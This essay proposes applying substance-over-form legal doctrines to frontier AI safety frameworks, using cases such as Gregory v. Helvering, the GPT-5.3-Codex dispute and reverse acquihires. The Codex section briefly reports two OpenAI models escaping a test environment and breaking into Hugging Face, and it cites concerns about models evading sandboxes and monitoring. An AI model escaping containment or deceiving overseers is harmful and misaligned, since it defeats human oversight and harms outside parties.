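# Substance-over-form doctrines as a model for judging AI safety compliance

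## What substance over form means, and which AI safety promises it could judge

Substance over form is a legal principle under which a court or regulator judges an arrangement by what it does, whatever its documents call it. The principle is best known from tax law, and securities and antitrust law have their own versions. Companies that train advanced AI models publish safety promises, which some laws now require them to keep. The principle could help judge whether a company that follows the wording of its promises has changed its behavior. Using the older doctrines this way is a proposal, not existing law, and little has been written directly about it.

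The usual starting point in tax law is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a dispute over a company that existed for six days. Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares of Monitor Securities Corporation. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the proceeds. If United had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend, at a higher rate than on a capital gain. But the Revenue Act of 1928 let a shareholder receive stock without immediate tax in a corporate "reorganization", which it defined to include a transfer of assets from one corporation to another that the first corporation's shareholders controlled right afterwards.

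According to LexPlug's case summary of *Gregory v. Helvering*, Gregory created a new company, Averill Corporation, on September 18, 1928. On September 21, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all of its stock to Gregory. Three days later, Averill dissolved and distributed the Monitor shares to her, and she sold them at once. Averill did no other business, and nobody had intended it to.

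Gregory had met every word of the statute, and the Board of Tax Appeals ruled for her. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1934, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal. It held that a reorganization must satisfy the statute's intent as well as its technical requirements, according to *Gregory v. Helvering*, a summary by the law firm Freeman Law. Congress had wanted to spare businesses a tax bill when they reorganized and kept operating, but Averill had no business to operate. The Court therefore disregarded the reorganization and taxed Gregory as if United had paid her a dividend.

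Gregory lost because, leaving the tax saving aside, nothing that Congress meant by a reorganization had taken place. Her wish to save tax did not decide the case, since the Supreme Court accepted that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits. The appeals court had said that there is "not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes", a line that later judges still quote, as vLex's *Gregory v. Helvering* records.

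### Form, substance and avoidance

Form is what an arrangement is on paper: its wording, label, legal structure and sequence of steps. Substance is what the arrangement actually does: who decides, who gains or loses, and what changes as a result. In Gregory's case, the form was a reorganization through Averill, and the substance was a company giving valuable shares to its only owner. Paper compliance means meeting the wording of a rule or promise while otherwise acting as one would have without it, as Gregory did.

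Lawyers distinguish lawful planning, avoidance and evasion, though the borders between them are disputed. Lawful planning uses a choice that lawmakers intended to offer, such as paying into a tax-free pension account. Avoidance obeys the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. The taxpayer usually discloses the facts and argues about their legal effect, as Gregory did. Evasion breaks the law and hides the facts, for instance with a false return, and can be a crime.

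The same distinctions carry over to AI developers. If strict duties apply only to very large models, a developer's decision to build a smaller, weaker one is planning. A developer that reports safety tests it never ran is doing something close to evasion, and a ban on false statements is enough to catch it. A developer that promises outside testing before every release but gives the testers one afternoon has told no lie and has literally kept its promise. Substance-over-form doctrines exist for cases like this one, which are hard because planning and avoidance look alike on paper and can be told apart only by the purpose of the rule.

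### Why three fields of law look past form

Tax law often taxes transactions very differently even when their economic results are nearly the same. Taxpayers can then choose the form that is taxed less, and advisers can sell a successful scheme to many clients. No legislature can foresee and prohibit every scheme. US courts responded with the economic substance doctrine, which denies tax benefits to a transaction that changes nothing but the taxpayer's tax or has no substantial non-tax purpose. They also developed the step transaction doctrine, which treats formally separate steps as one transaction when they belong together. Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom have each enacted a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), a statute that lets the tax authority cancel the benefits of arrangements that follow the wording of tax law but abuse its purpose.

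Securities law uses an economic reality test, which classifies an instrument by how it works rather than by its name. People who sell shares and bonds to the public must disclose what they are selling, and promoters tried to escape that duty by giving what they sold another name. In the 1940s a Florida company sold strips of orange grove together with contracts to tend the trees and market the fruit. On paper the buyers owned land, but most of them knew nothing about farming and had put money into a business that others ran. The Supreme Court treated the package as a security in *Howey* (1946).

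Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and an agreement takes at least two parties. Corporate structure can make the number of parties look larger or smaller than it is. The nineteenth-century trusts put the shares of many companies in the hands of common trustees, so one group ran companies that were still legally separate. A parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary are also two legal persons, but no competition disappears when they coordinate. Under the single-entity doctrine, courts ask whether the parties are separate centers of decision-making, whatever their corporate form.

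### Voluntary safety frameworks

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made commitments that a similar inquiry could test. The oldest of these commitments are voluntary. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer explains how it will assess severe risks from its models and what safeguards it will apply. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. A typical threshold is the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon.

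In May 2024, around an AI summit in Seoul, leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish such frameworks, to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below that level. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares nine AI governance schemes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It counts 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments and places them among the lightest of the nine schemes. No authority enforces the commitments, but a watchdog called the Midas Project grades the signatories. According to CSIS, Anthropic did best with a B–, and the other leading developers got a C or worse. These grades measure how well a company kept the pledge, not whether the pledge changed what the company did.

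### Frameworks required by law

California turned the voluntary practice into a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenues, combined with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

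A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

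Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to the draft cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception.

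SB 53 leaves most of the content of a safety framework to the developer. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, points out that the act does not expressly require developers to assess catastrophic risk, and does not forbid them to release a model that poses one. But the act does make a company's own words binding. The wording therefore matters a great deal, and companies have an awkward incentive to write vague frameworks because they are easier to obey.

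The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. SB 53 requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, while RAISE requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows. Large developers must register, pay for their own oversight and, if privately held, name everyone who owns 5 percent or more. RAISE also creates an oversight office with power to write rules. California's agency has no such broad power, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York office could write a rule against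 a form of paper compliance once it has seen it. However, RAISE lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections for safety staff.

New York's enforcers are only just starting. The oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened its registration portal on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to bring cases under the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Illinois also has a frontier AI law (AEI, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*), and CSIS says it requires outside evaluation. A December 2025 presidential order exposes all of these state laws to federal challenge by directing agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome.

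The European Union's AI Act is broader than the American laws. Its safety duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European AI Office can designate smaller models as well. Developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice provides the detail. The code's list of risks includes harmful manipulation, which the American laws omit. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Kodama and Chen (2026) name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. Meta declined to sign and must show by other adequate means that it complies with the act.

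| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
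| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; oversight office for registration | European Commission, through its AI Office |

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, describes the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they hold most of the expertise, and public bodies then verify what the companies claim. The statute provides little of the standard that verification needs. It has no general anti-avoidance rule, but it blocks two obvious maneuvers by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own and later training to the original run. It also instructs courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". A court could use that clause as a starting point for reasoning as in *Gregory*, but it is unknown whether one will.

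### Corporate structures

Some developers have also built safety commitments into their ownership and control. Anthropic created a trust whose members hold no stake in the company and can elect directors to its board. OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025 left a nonprofit foundation in control of its for-profit business. These structures are meant to let someone put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. SB 53 requires a framework to describe "internal governance practices", and New York will collect the names of owners, but neither state law tests whether a trust or foundation could stop a release in practice. Antitrust law comes closest to testing this, since its single-entity doctrine depends on who makes the decisions.

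### What counts as constraint

A commitment constrains a developer if it makes the developer do something burdensome that it would not otherwise have done. Suppose a company delays a model by six weeks. Its safety framework constrained it if the delay happened because the model crossed a capability threshold in testing, but not if the data center was late, even if the announcement mentioned safety. An assessor (a regulator, court, auditor, board or outside watchdog) cannot observe what the company would have done without the commitment, so it has to infer this counterfactual, for example from earlier plans or from what rivals did.

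A threshold that no model has reached has not yet constrained a developer but may do so later, so the assessor has to judge what would happen when a model reaches it. A law can also begin by requiring what companies already do. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, which suggests that the duty to publish one changed little for them at first. But it would constrain a developer that later wanted to drop or ignore its framework. A commitment that fails this test can still be lawful and useful. For example, publishing risk assessments gives outsiders information even when the company's conduct stays the same.

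Judging a particular developer takes several steps, and their order matters. The assessor first settles which document binds the developer and whether to read it by its words or by its purpose. The assessor then decides whether a rule covers a model, a release or a deal, since it may apply despite the label. If the developer split an arrangement into parts, or rewrote a rule shortly before a release, the assessor must decide whether to treat the steps as one. Only then can the assessor judge whether the commitment changed anything and what the developer was trying to achieve. Even a demanding commitment depends on a person with the power to stop a release, so the assessor must find out who that is. These steps all require evidence from inside a private company, whereas in *Gregory* the transactions were open and the argument was about their legal effect. The last steps are to settle the burden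 of proof and the penalty, which for Gregory was the tax she had tried to avoid.

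## Reading the promise: which document binds, and by its words or its purpose

An assessor begins by collecting every document in which the developer made the promise. For a large frontier developer, these may include a framework for regulators, an older voluntary framework, the Seoul pledge and many system cards, which are the reports on testing and safeguards that companies publish with new models. Some of these documents are legally binding because a statute obliges the developer to follow them. A developer that breaks the others faces criticism but no fine. The assessor also needs to know which document staff use when they decide on a release, and it may not be the legally binding one.

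Breaking a voluntary promise can sometimes have legal as well as reputational consequences. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk covers more than the official framework, so a false claim in a voluntary document could also break the law. The US Federal Trade Commission has similarly treated companies' breaches of their own privacy policies as deception. But a company can usually withdraw a voluntary promise, and doing so openly is not a false statement.

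### Two documents at each company

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI. The policy originally consisted of conditional commitments to apply certain safeguards or pause if a model reached a certain capability. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited the policy as an example of the practices the law would formalize.

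Shortly before the law took effect, however, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it announced "will serve as our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". The older policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic accordingly calls that policy "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks".

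OpenAI has divided its promises in much the same way. It uses its older document, the Preparedness Framework, to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a *Frontier Governance Framework* "focused on specific regulatory obligations". This newer document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53. In Europe it is only the public summary of a fuller document, which an assessor there would need to obtain.

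The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the newer document describe dangerous cyber capabilities in nearly the same words, but OpenAI promises different responses in each.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Middle level of cyber capability | "High": the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | "Tier 2": the model helps small organizations substantially by removing the same bottlenecks |
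| What OpenAI promises at that level | Security controls, safeguards against misuse for outside release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | "Appropriate" mitigations, and no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Top level of cyber capability | "Critical": the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | "Tier 3": almost identical wording |
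| What OpenAI promises at that level | To halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | The same general promise as at Tier 2, with no express halt |
| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |

Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the people who test it.

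The Midas Project, the watchdog that grades the Seoul signatories, objects to this kind of arrangement at Anthropic, which has both a voluntary policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls the framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass.

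The criticism partly fits OpenAI's documents. The legally binding document is broader than the voluntary one because it includes harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it counts much smaller disasters as severe. But its promises are weaker. If a model reached the top cyber level, OpenAI could keep developing it without breaking any express term of the binding document, but doing so would break the voluntary one unless adequate safeguards were already specified.

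Both companies say they keep two documents because each serves a different purpose. Anthropic says that its voluntary policy may go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them. OpenAI says that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on the laws' computing thresholds. These are good reasons to have a separate legal document, but they don't explain why the same cyber threshold triggers a list of safeguards in one document and only "appropriate" mitigations in the other. OpenAI could have copied the list into its official framework under SB 53, but the law's incentive to write vaguely applies only to that framework.

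Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 would keep companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. In February 2026 it removed from the voluntary policy its commitment to pause if it could not meet its safety standards. Because it did so publicly, this did not contradict the statement, but SB 53 did not protect the commitment. An Anthropic insider wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if its rivals did not make similar ones.

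The evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff follow the voluntary document, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Even the binding document, the Frontier Governance Framework, refers readers to an appendix of the older Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on releases. An assessor who read only the binding document would therefore miss much of how OpenAI makes its decisions.

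### Literal and purposive reading

Once the assessor has established which document binds the developer, someone will disagree about what it means. An assessor who reads it literally holds the developer to the ordinary meaning of its words. One who reads it purposively works out what the promise was for and prefers the meaning that serves that purpose. Literal reading lets everyone know in advance what the developer has to do, but it also makes it easy to comply on paper while defeating the promise's purpose. Purposive reading can catch this, but the assessor may end up enforcing promises the developer never made.

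*Gregory* is the classic case of purposive reading in tax. In the appeals court's opinion, Judge Learned Hand wrote that the meaning of a sentence may be more than that of its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". But Hand was reading a statute, while a safety framework is a company's description of its own plans, and no legislature debated its purpose or voted on it.

In an opening recital of the EU Code of Practice's safety and security chapter, signatories accept that its commitments should be read in light of their objective, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. The recital adds that purposive interpretation is particularly important because AI is developing so fast. A signatory that satisfies the wording of a commitment but does nothing about the risk therefore has a weak defense. California's instruction to construe SB 53 liberally applies only to the act. A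 company's framework is not part of the act, so a California court would have to decide for itself how to read one.

The choice between literal wording and purpose matters for a word like "appropriate" in OpenAI's binding document. Read literally, the word leaves almost everything to the company. An assessor reading for purpose could ask which safeguards OpenAI itself thinks a model with these capabilities needs. The Preparedness Framework sets these out for a nearly identical threshold, and OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The assessor could then treat the voluntary framework as evidence of what the binding document requires, although OpenAI could reply that it kept the two separate to avoid this.

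Reading in a duty to halt development would be harder. OpenAI writes that it "may" approve a model for continued development and internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that it should not approve one when the risk is unacceptable, but the implication is much weaker than the express halt in the Preparedness Framework.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A dispute in February 2026 depended on the wording of a single table. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time. It did so as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. The model had passed all three of the company's warning tests, which included solving 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for its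 predecessor.

A table in the Preparedness Framework lists, for each threshold, the possible harm and the safeguards OpenAI will require. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", and sets no other condition. The concern is that a model skilled at hacking could break through the sandboxes and monitoring OpenAI uses to control it.

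OpenAI had not prepared the full safeguards. It had been monitoring its internal use of Codex models for five months, but it reviewed that use only after it happened. OpenAI conceded that such monitoring does not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report, where the framework requires it to show that its protections work.

In a note in the system card, OpenAI explained why it believed it had still complied. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

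The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

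OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the table, but in the column that describes the harm. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI explains that it chooses safeguards by first identifying how the harm could come about. If the harm requires long-range autonomy, a safeguard against it serves little purpose when the model lacks that ability. This purposive argument favors the company, while the literal reading favors its critics, so reading a promise by its purpose does not always make it stricter.

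Another part of the framework counts against OpenAI's reading, under which the company needs no safeguards report unless it first finds that the model is autonomous. The framework lists several claims that OpenAI might make to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". On this account, OpenAI would argue in the report, with evidence, that the model lacks autonomy, rather than use that as a reason not to write one. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews such reports, would then decide whether the evidence was good enough.

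That difference mattered because OpenAI could not measure autonomy well, admitting that it had no robust tests or thresholds for it and "had to lean on proxy evaluations", such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. A spokesperson said that internal experts had confirmed the result. The other evidence in the system card is mixed. A US government testing body saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations.

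The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, argued that OpenAI's defense fails even on its own reading of the framework. If OpenAI could not rule out High autonomy, it should have assumed it, as it had done for cyber capability. Mowshowitz overstates the case somewhat when he writes that OpenAI "admits" it could not rule this out, since the company admitted only that its tests were not robust. The framework also defines no "High" level of autonomy. Still, OpenAI was inconsistent, because it took a cautious approach to its uncertainty about cyber capability but released the model despite its uncertainty about autonomy.

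On balance, the critics have the better reading. The safeguards column is unconditional, and OpenAI's appeal to purpose works only if the model lacked autonomy, which the company was poorly placed to know. Whether the release was unlawful also depends on whether the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 at the time. The Frontier Governance Framework did not appear until May, and in its reported replies in February, OpenAI disputed the Preparedness Framework's meaning but not its legal force. California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

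The autonomy question arose again in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, reportedly operating on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that the missing condition was now clearly met and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). The incident is weak evidence of what the February model could do, but it suggests that OpenAI's judgments of autonomy were unreliable, since its chief scientist said the company had not monitored the escaped model because it underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

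By July, Nolan was describing the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. If OpenAI's new official framework replaced it for legal purposes in May, the conduct that the Midas Project called unlawful in February might have broken only a voluntary policy had it happened after the change. A separate dispute concerns risk tiers missing from OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Holding the author to the form

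Under tax law, the tax authority may look through a form that the taxpayer chose, but the taxpayer generally may not. The usual citation for this rule is the Supreme Court's 1974 decision in *Commissioner v. National Alfalfa Dehydrating & Milling Co.*

National Alfalfa had issued bonds with a face value of $50 each in exchange for its own preferred shares, which were trading at about $33. It claimed the $17 difference as a cost of borrowing, which it could deduct over the life of the bonds. It argued that the exchange was economically the same as selling the bonds for $33 in cash and buying back the shares with the money. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court did not. The Court said that a taxpayer may arrange its affairs as it likes, but must then accept the tax consequences, "whether contemplated or not". It can't claim the benefits of another route it could have taken but did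 not.

The asymmetry exists because the taxpayer picked the form, knew the facts and could have picked another. If it could disown the form later, it would wait to see which description saved more tax. The rule has exceptions. In 1939 the Supreme Court let a department store treat the sale and leaseback of its buildings, as the deal appeared on paper, as a loan because it amounted to one. Some courts now require strong proof from a taxpayer who wants to contradict its own documents, and others let it do so only on grounds such as fraud or duress.

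OpenAI was in much the same position as National Alfalfa. It wrote the table, and SB 53 let it change its framework at any time, as long as it did so publicly. OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but instead it asked to be judged by the rule it had meant to write. If it had made the change, outsiders would have seen it narrow a safeguard just as a model was about to trigger it.

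But *National Alfalfa* doesn't settle how to read unclear words. The company there knew what form it had used and wanted the tax treatment of a different one. Contract law has a closer rule, *contra proferentem*. If a term remains ambiguous after other methods of interpretation have failed, courts prefer the meaning less favorable to the party that drafted it. This rule suits safety frameworks well in one respect, because the developer writes the framework alone and the public has to rely on wording it can't negotiate.

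Applying the rule to AI developers raises serious objections. SB 53 imposes penalties, and courts usually read such laws narrowly so that people have fair warning of what is forbidden. The rule could also discourage good promises, since a developer that promised only "appropriate" measures would have little to fear. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke its framework, but he complains that the law would punish the company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. Similarly, GovAI says of Anthropic's revised policy that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain commitments it will not follow.

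These objections are stronger against a large fine than against a finding that the developer broke its promise. An assessor could hold the developer to the less favorable reading if an ordinary informed reader would have read the text that way and the developer had time to correct the wording before relying on another meaning. A good-faith mistake about an unclear phrase could then reduce the penalty without changing the finding. To limit the reward for vagueness, the assessor could read "appropriate" in light of the developer's more detailed documents. Under this approach, OpenAI should have either written the misalignment safeguards report or openly amended its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

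## Looking past labels: does the rule cover this model, release or deal?

A developer can escape a safety promise by describing its product as something the promise doesn't cover. It may say that a limit on dishonesty doesn't apply to a coding tool, or that a much stronger product is only a new mode of a model it has already tested. Such descriptions are sometimes accurate. Courts have spent eighty years deciding when to accept the name on a financial instrument, and most of the answer comes from three Supreme Court cases.

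### When a name is enough in securities law

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946), an orange-grove company planted about 500 acres a year, kept half and sold the rest. Most buyers were business and professional people from outside Florida, and many were guests at a hotel the company owned beside the groves. Most held only an acre or two, too little to farm alone. A sister firm offered them a service contract, usually for ten years with no right to cancel. The contract gave the firm full possession of the land, and buyers could not enter to market the crop without the firm's consent. The firm pooled the fruit and paid each owner a share of the net profits.

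The Securities Act of 1933 listed an "investment contract" as a kind of security but did not define it. The Court defined it as a scheme in which a person invests money in a common enterprise and expects profits solely from the efforts of others. The grove sales met all four elements. Buyers paid for their strips, and pooling the fruit made the business a common enterprise. The company led them to expect about 10 percent a year over ten years, and its sister firm did all the work. The lower courts had treated the deal as only a land sale and a management agreement, but the Court held that the legal terminology made no difference. It also held that an honest mistake about the law was no excuse.

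Justice Frankfurter dissented. Nine of the 51 buyers had declined the service contract, and all of them had inspected the land before buying. Frankfurter argued that these contracts were not evasive just because other people used similar ones to evade the law. The majority answered that the act covers offers as well as sales, and the company had offered everyone the full package.

Looking past the name can also show that a law does not apply. Co-op City, a subsidized housing complex in New York, required tenants to buy 18 shares of "stock" for each room, at $25 a share. When average monthly charges rose from an estimated $23.02 a room to $39.68, 57 residents sued for securities fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *United Housing Foundation, Inc. v. Forman* (1975). The shares paid no dividends, carried no votes of their own and could not serve as collateral. A departing tenant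 had to offer them back at the original price. They were in effect a refundable deposit on an apartment, and nobody had bought them to make money.

Ten years later, the sellers of a sawmill tried to use this reasoning in their defense. Ivan Landreth and his sons had sold all the stock of their lumber company, and the buyers sued under the securities laws after the mill did worse than they expected. The sellers argued that the buyers had really purchased a business to control, not an investment. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Landreth Timber Co. v. Landreth* (1985). Common stock usually pays dividends out of profits, can be traded, can be pledged for a loan, carries votes in proportion to the shares held, and can rise in value. The Landreths' stock had all five features, so the Court saw no need to look further. Under the sellers' approach, the law's coverage would have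 depended on who gained control in each sale, and the parties often could not have known whether the law applied until they had litigated the question.

A label is therefore conclusive only when the product has the features that usually go with it. The assessor can then stop there, and developers benefit from knowing in advance which rules apply. If some of the features are missing, the assessor has to examine how the product works.

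### The merger rule against avoidance

American merger law expressly requires regulators to look past a deal's form. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice before large acquisitions of stock or assets, and then to wait while the agencies review them. The agencies review most deals worth more than $133.9 million, according to the law firm Torys (2026). Some companies try to structure their deals to avoid filing. Under the FTC's *§ 801.90* (2010), the agencies disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding" the act's requirements and apply the act to the deal's substance.

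The agencies have seldom used this rule. The law firm HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes one case. In 2016, Toshiba needed the money from selling its medical subsidiary to Canon before its financial year ended, which left no time for a merger review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for a single nonvoting share and options, and a newly created company bought the voting shares for a nominal sum, so Canon did not yet formally control the subsidiary. The agencies alleged that Canon already bore the whole risk of gain or loss, and Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million to settle.

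FTC staff later explained that they ask whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. If it did, the rule applies even when the motive was respectable, as Toshiba's need for cash was. HSF Kramer thinks this test is too simple. Two companies may deliberately price a deal just below the threshold without breaking any rule, because the buyer really has acquired less than the threshold amount.

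### Microsoft and Inflection

The hardest cases for the rule now come from the AI industry. Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan founded Inflection AI in 2022 to build Pi, a chatbot meant to be a kind and supportive companion. According to *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026), Pi attracted more than a million users, and the company raised over $1.5 billion at a valuation of about $4 billion.

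In March 2024 Suleyman left Inflection to run a new AI division at Microsoft, and Simonyan and nearly all of Inflection's roughly 70 employees joined him. Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million to license its technology and another $30 million for an agreement not to sue. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, then appointed new leaders and began selling its technology to businesses, while Microsoft took over the work on consumer chatbots. Neither company notified the American agencies. Formally, Microsoft had hired staff and bought a license, but Fridman calls the deal an acquisition in all but name.

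Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached a similar view of the facts. In its *Summary of phase 1 decision*, the CMA applied the British merger law test of whether separate "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct.

The CMA explained that an enterprise need not be a legal entity. It can be a group of employees and their know-how, if these allow a particular business activity to continue. The CMA therefore looked for economic continuity between Inflection's earlier work and what Microsoft acquired. It concluded that Microsoft had "substantively acquired" Inflection's capacity to develop models and chatbots, as quoted in Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Probe Into Microsoft's Inflection AI Staff Hiring*.

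The hiring was therefore a "relevant merger situation", so the CMA could review it. But it found no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition, as Thurrott's *UK CMA OKs Microsoft's Hiring of Inflection Team* reports, and cleared the deal on September 4, 2024. The CMA's approach does not cover every close relationship. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation (dates from the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023)).

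The CMA kept coverage separate from harm, and an assessor of AI safety should do the same. A finding that a framework covers a release means the developer owed the promised tests, but the model may still have been safe.

The Inflection deal also has an innocent explanation. Employees are free to change jobs, competition for them raises their pay, and a large company can give a small team computing power it could not otherwise afford. An assessor deciding between the two accounts would want to know what Inflection could still do after the team left, whether Microsoft used the technology it licensed, and how the companies explained the deal's structure in internal documents.

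The price is also evidence of whether a license is really an acquisition. Fridman suggests that a license fee that disguises a purchase should roughly equal the price of the whole company, less the expected cost of a merger review. By that measure, the $650 million Inflection payment is weak evidence of an acquisition, since the company was valued at $4 billion. The loss of almost the entire team is stronger evidence. Google's later deal with Character AI looks more like an acquisition on price, because Google paid $2.7 billion to a company valued at $1 billion.

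### Similar deals and the American response

Other large companies soon made similar deals, which lawyers call "reverse acquihires".

| Deal | Who moved | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Founders and nearly two-thirds of employees | Undisclosed |
| Google and Character AI, August 2024 | Founders and 30 employees | $2.7 billion |
| Amazon and Covariant, August 2024 | Founders and about a quarter of employees | $380 million |
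| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | Chief executive and some senior technical staff | $14 billion, which also bought a 49% stake |
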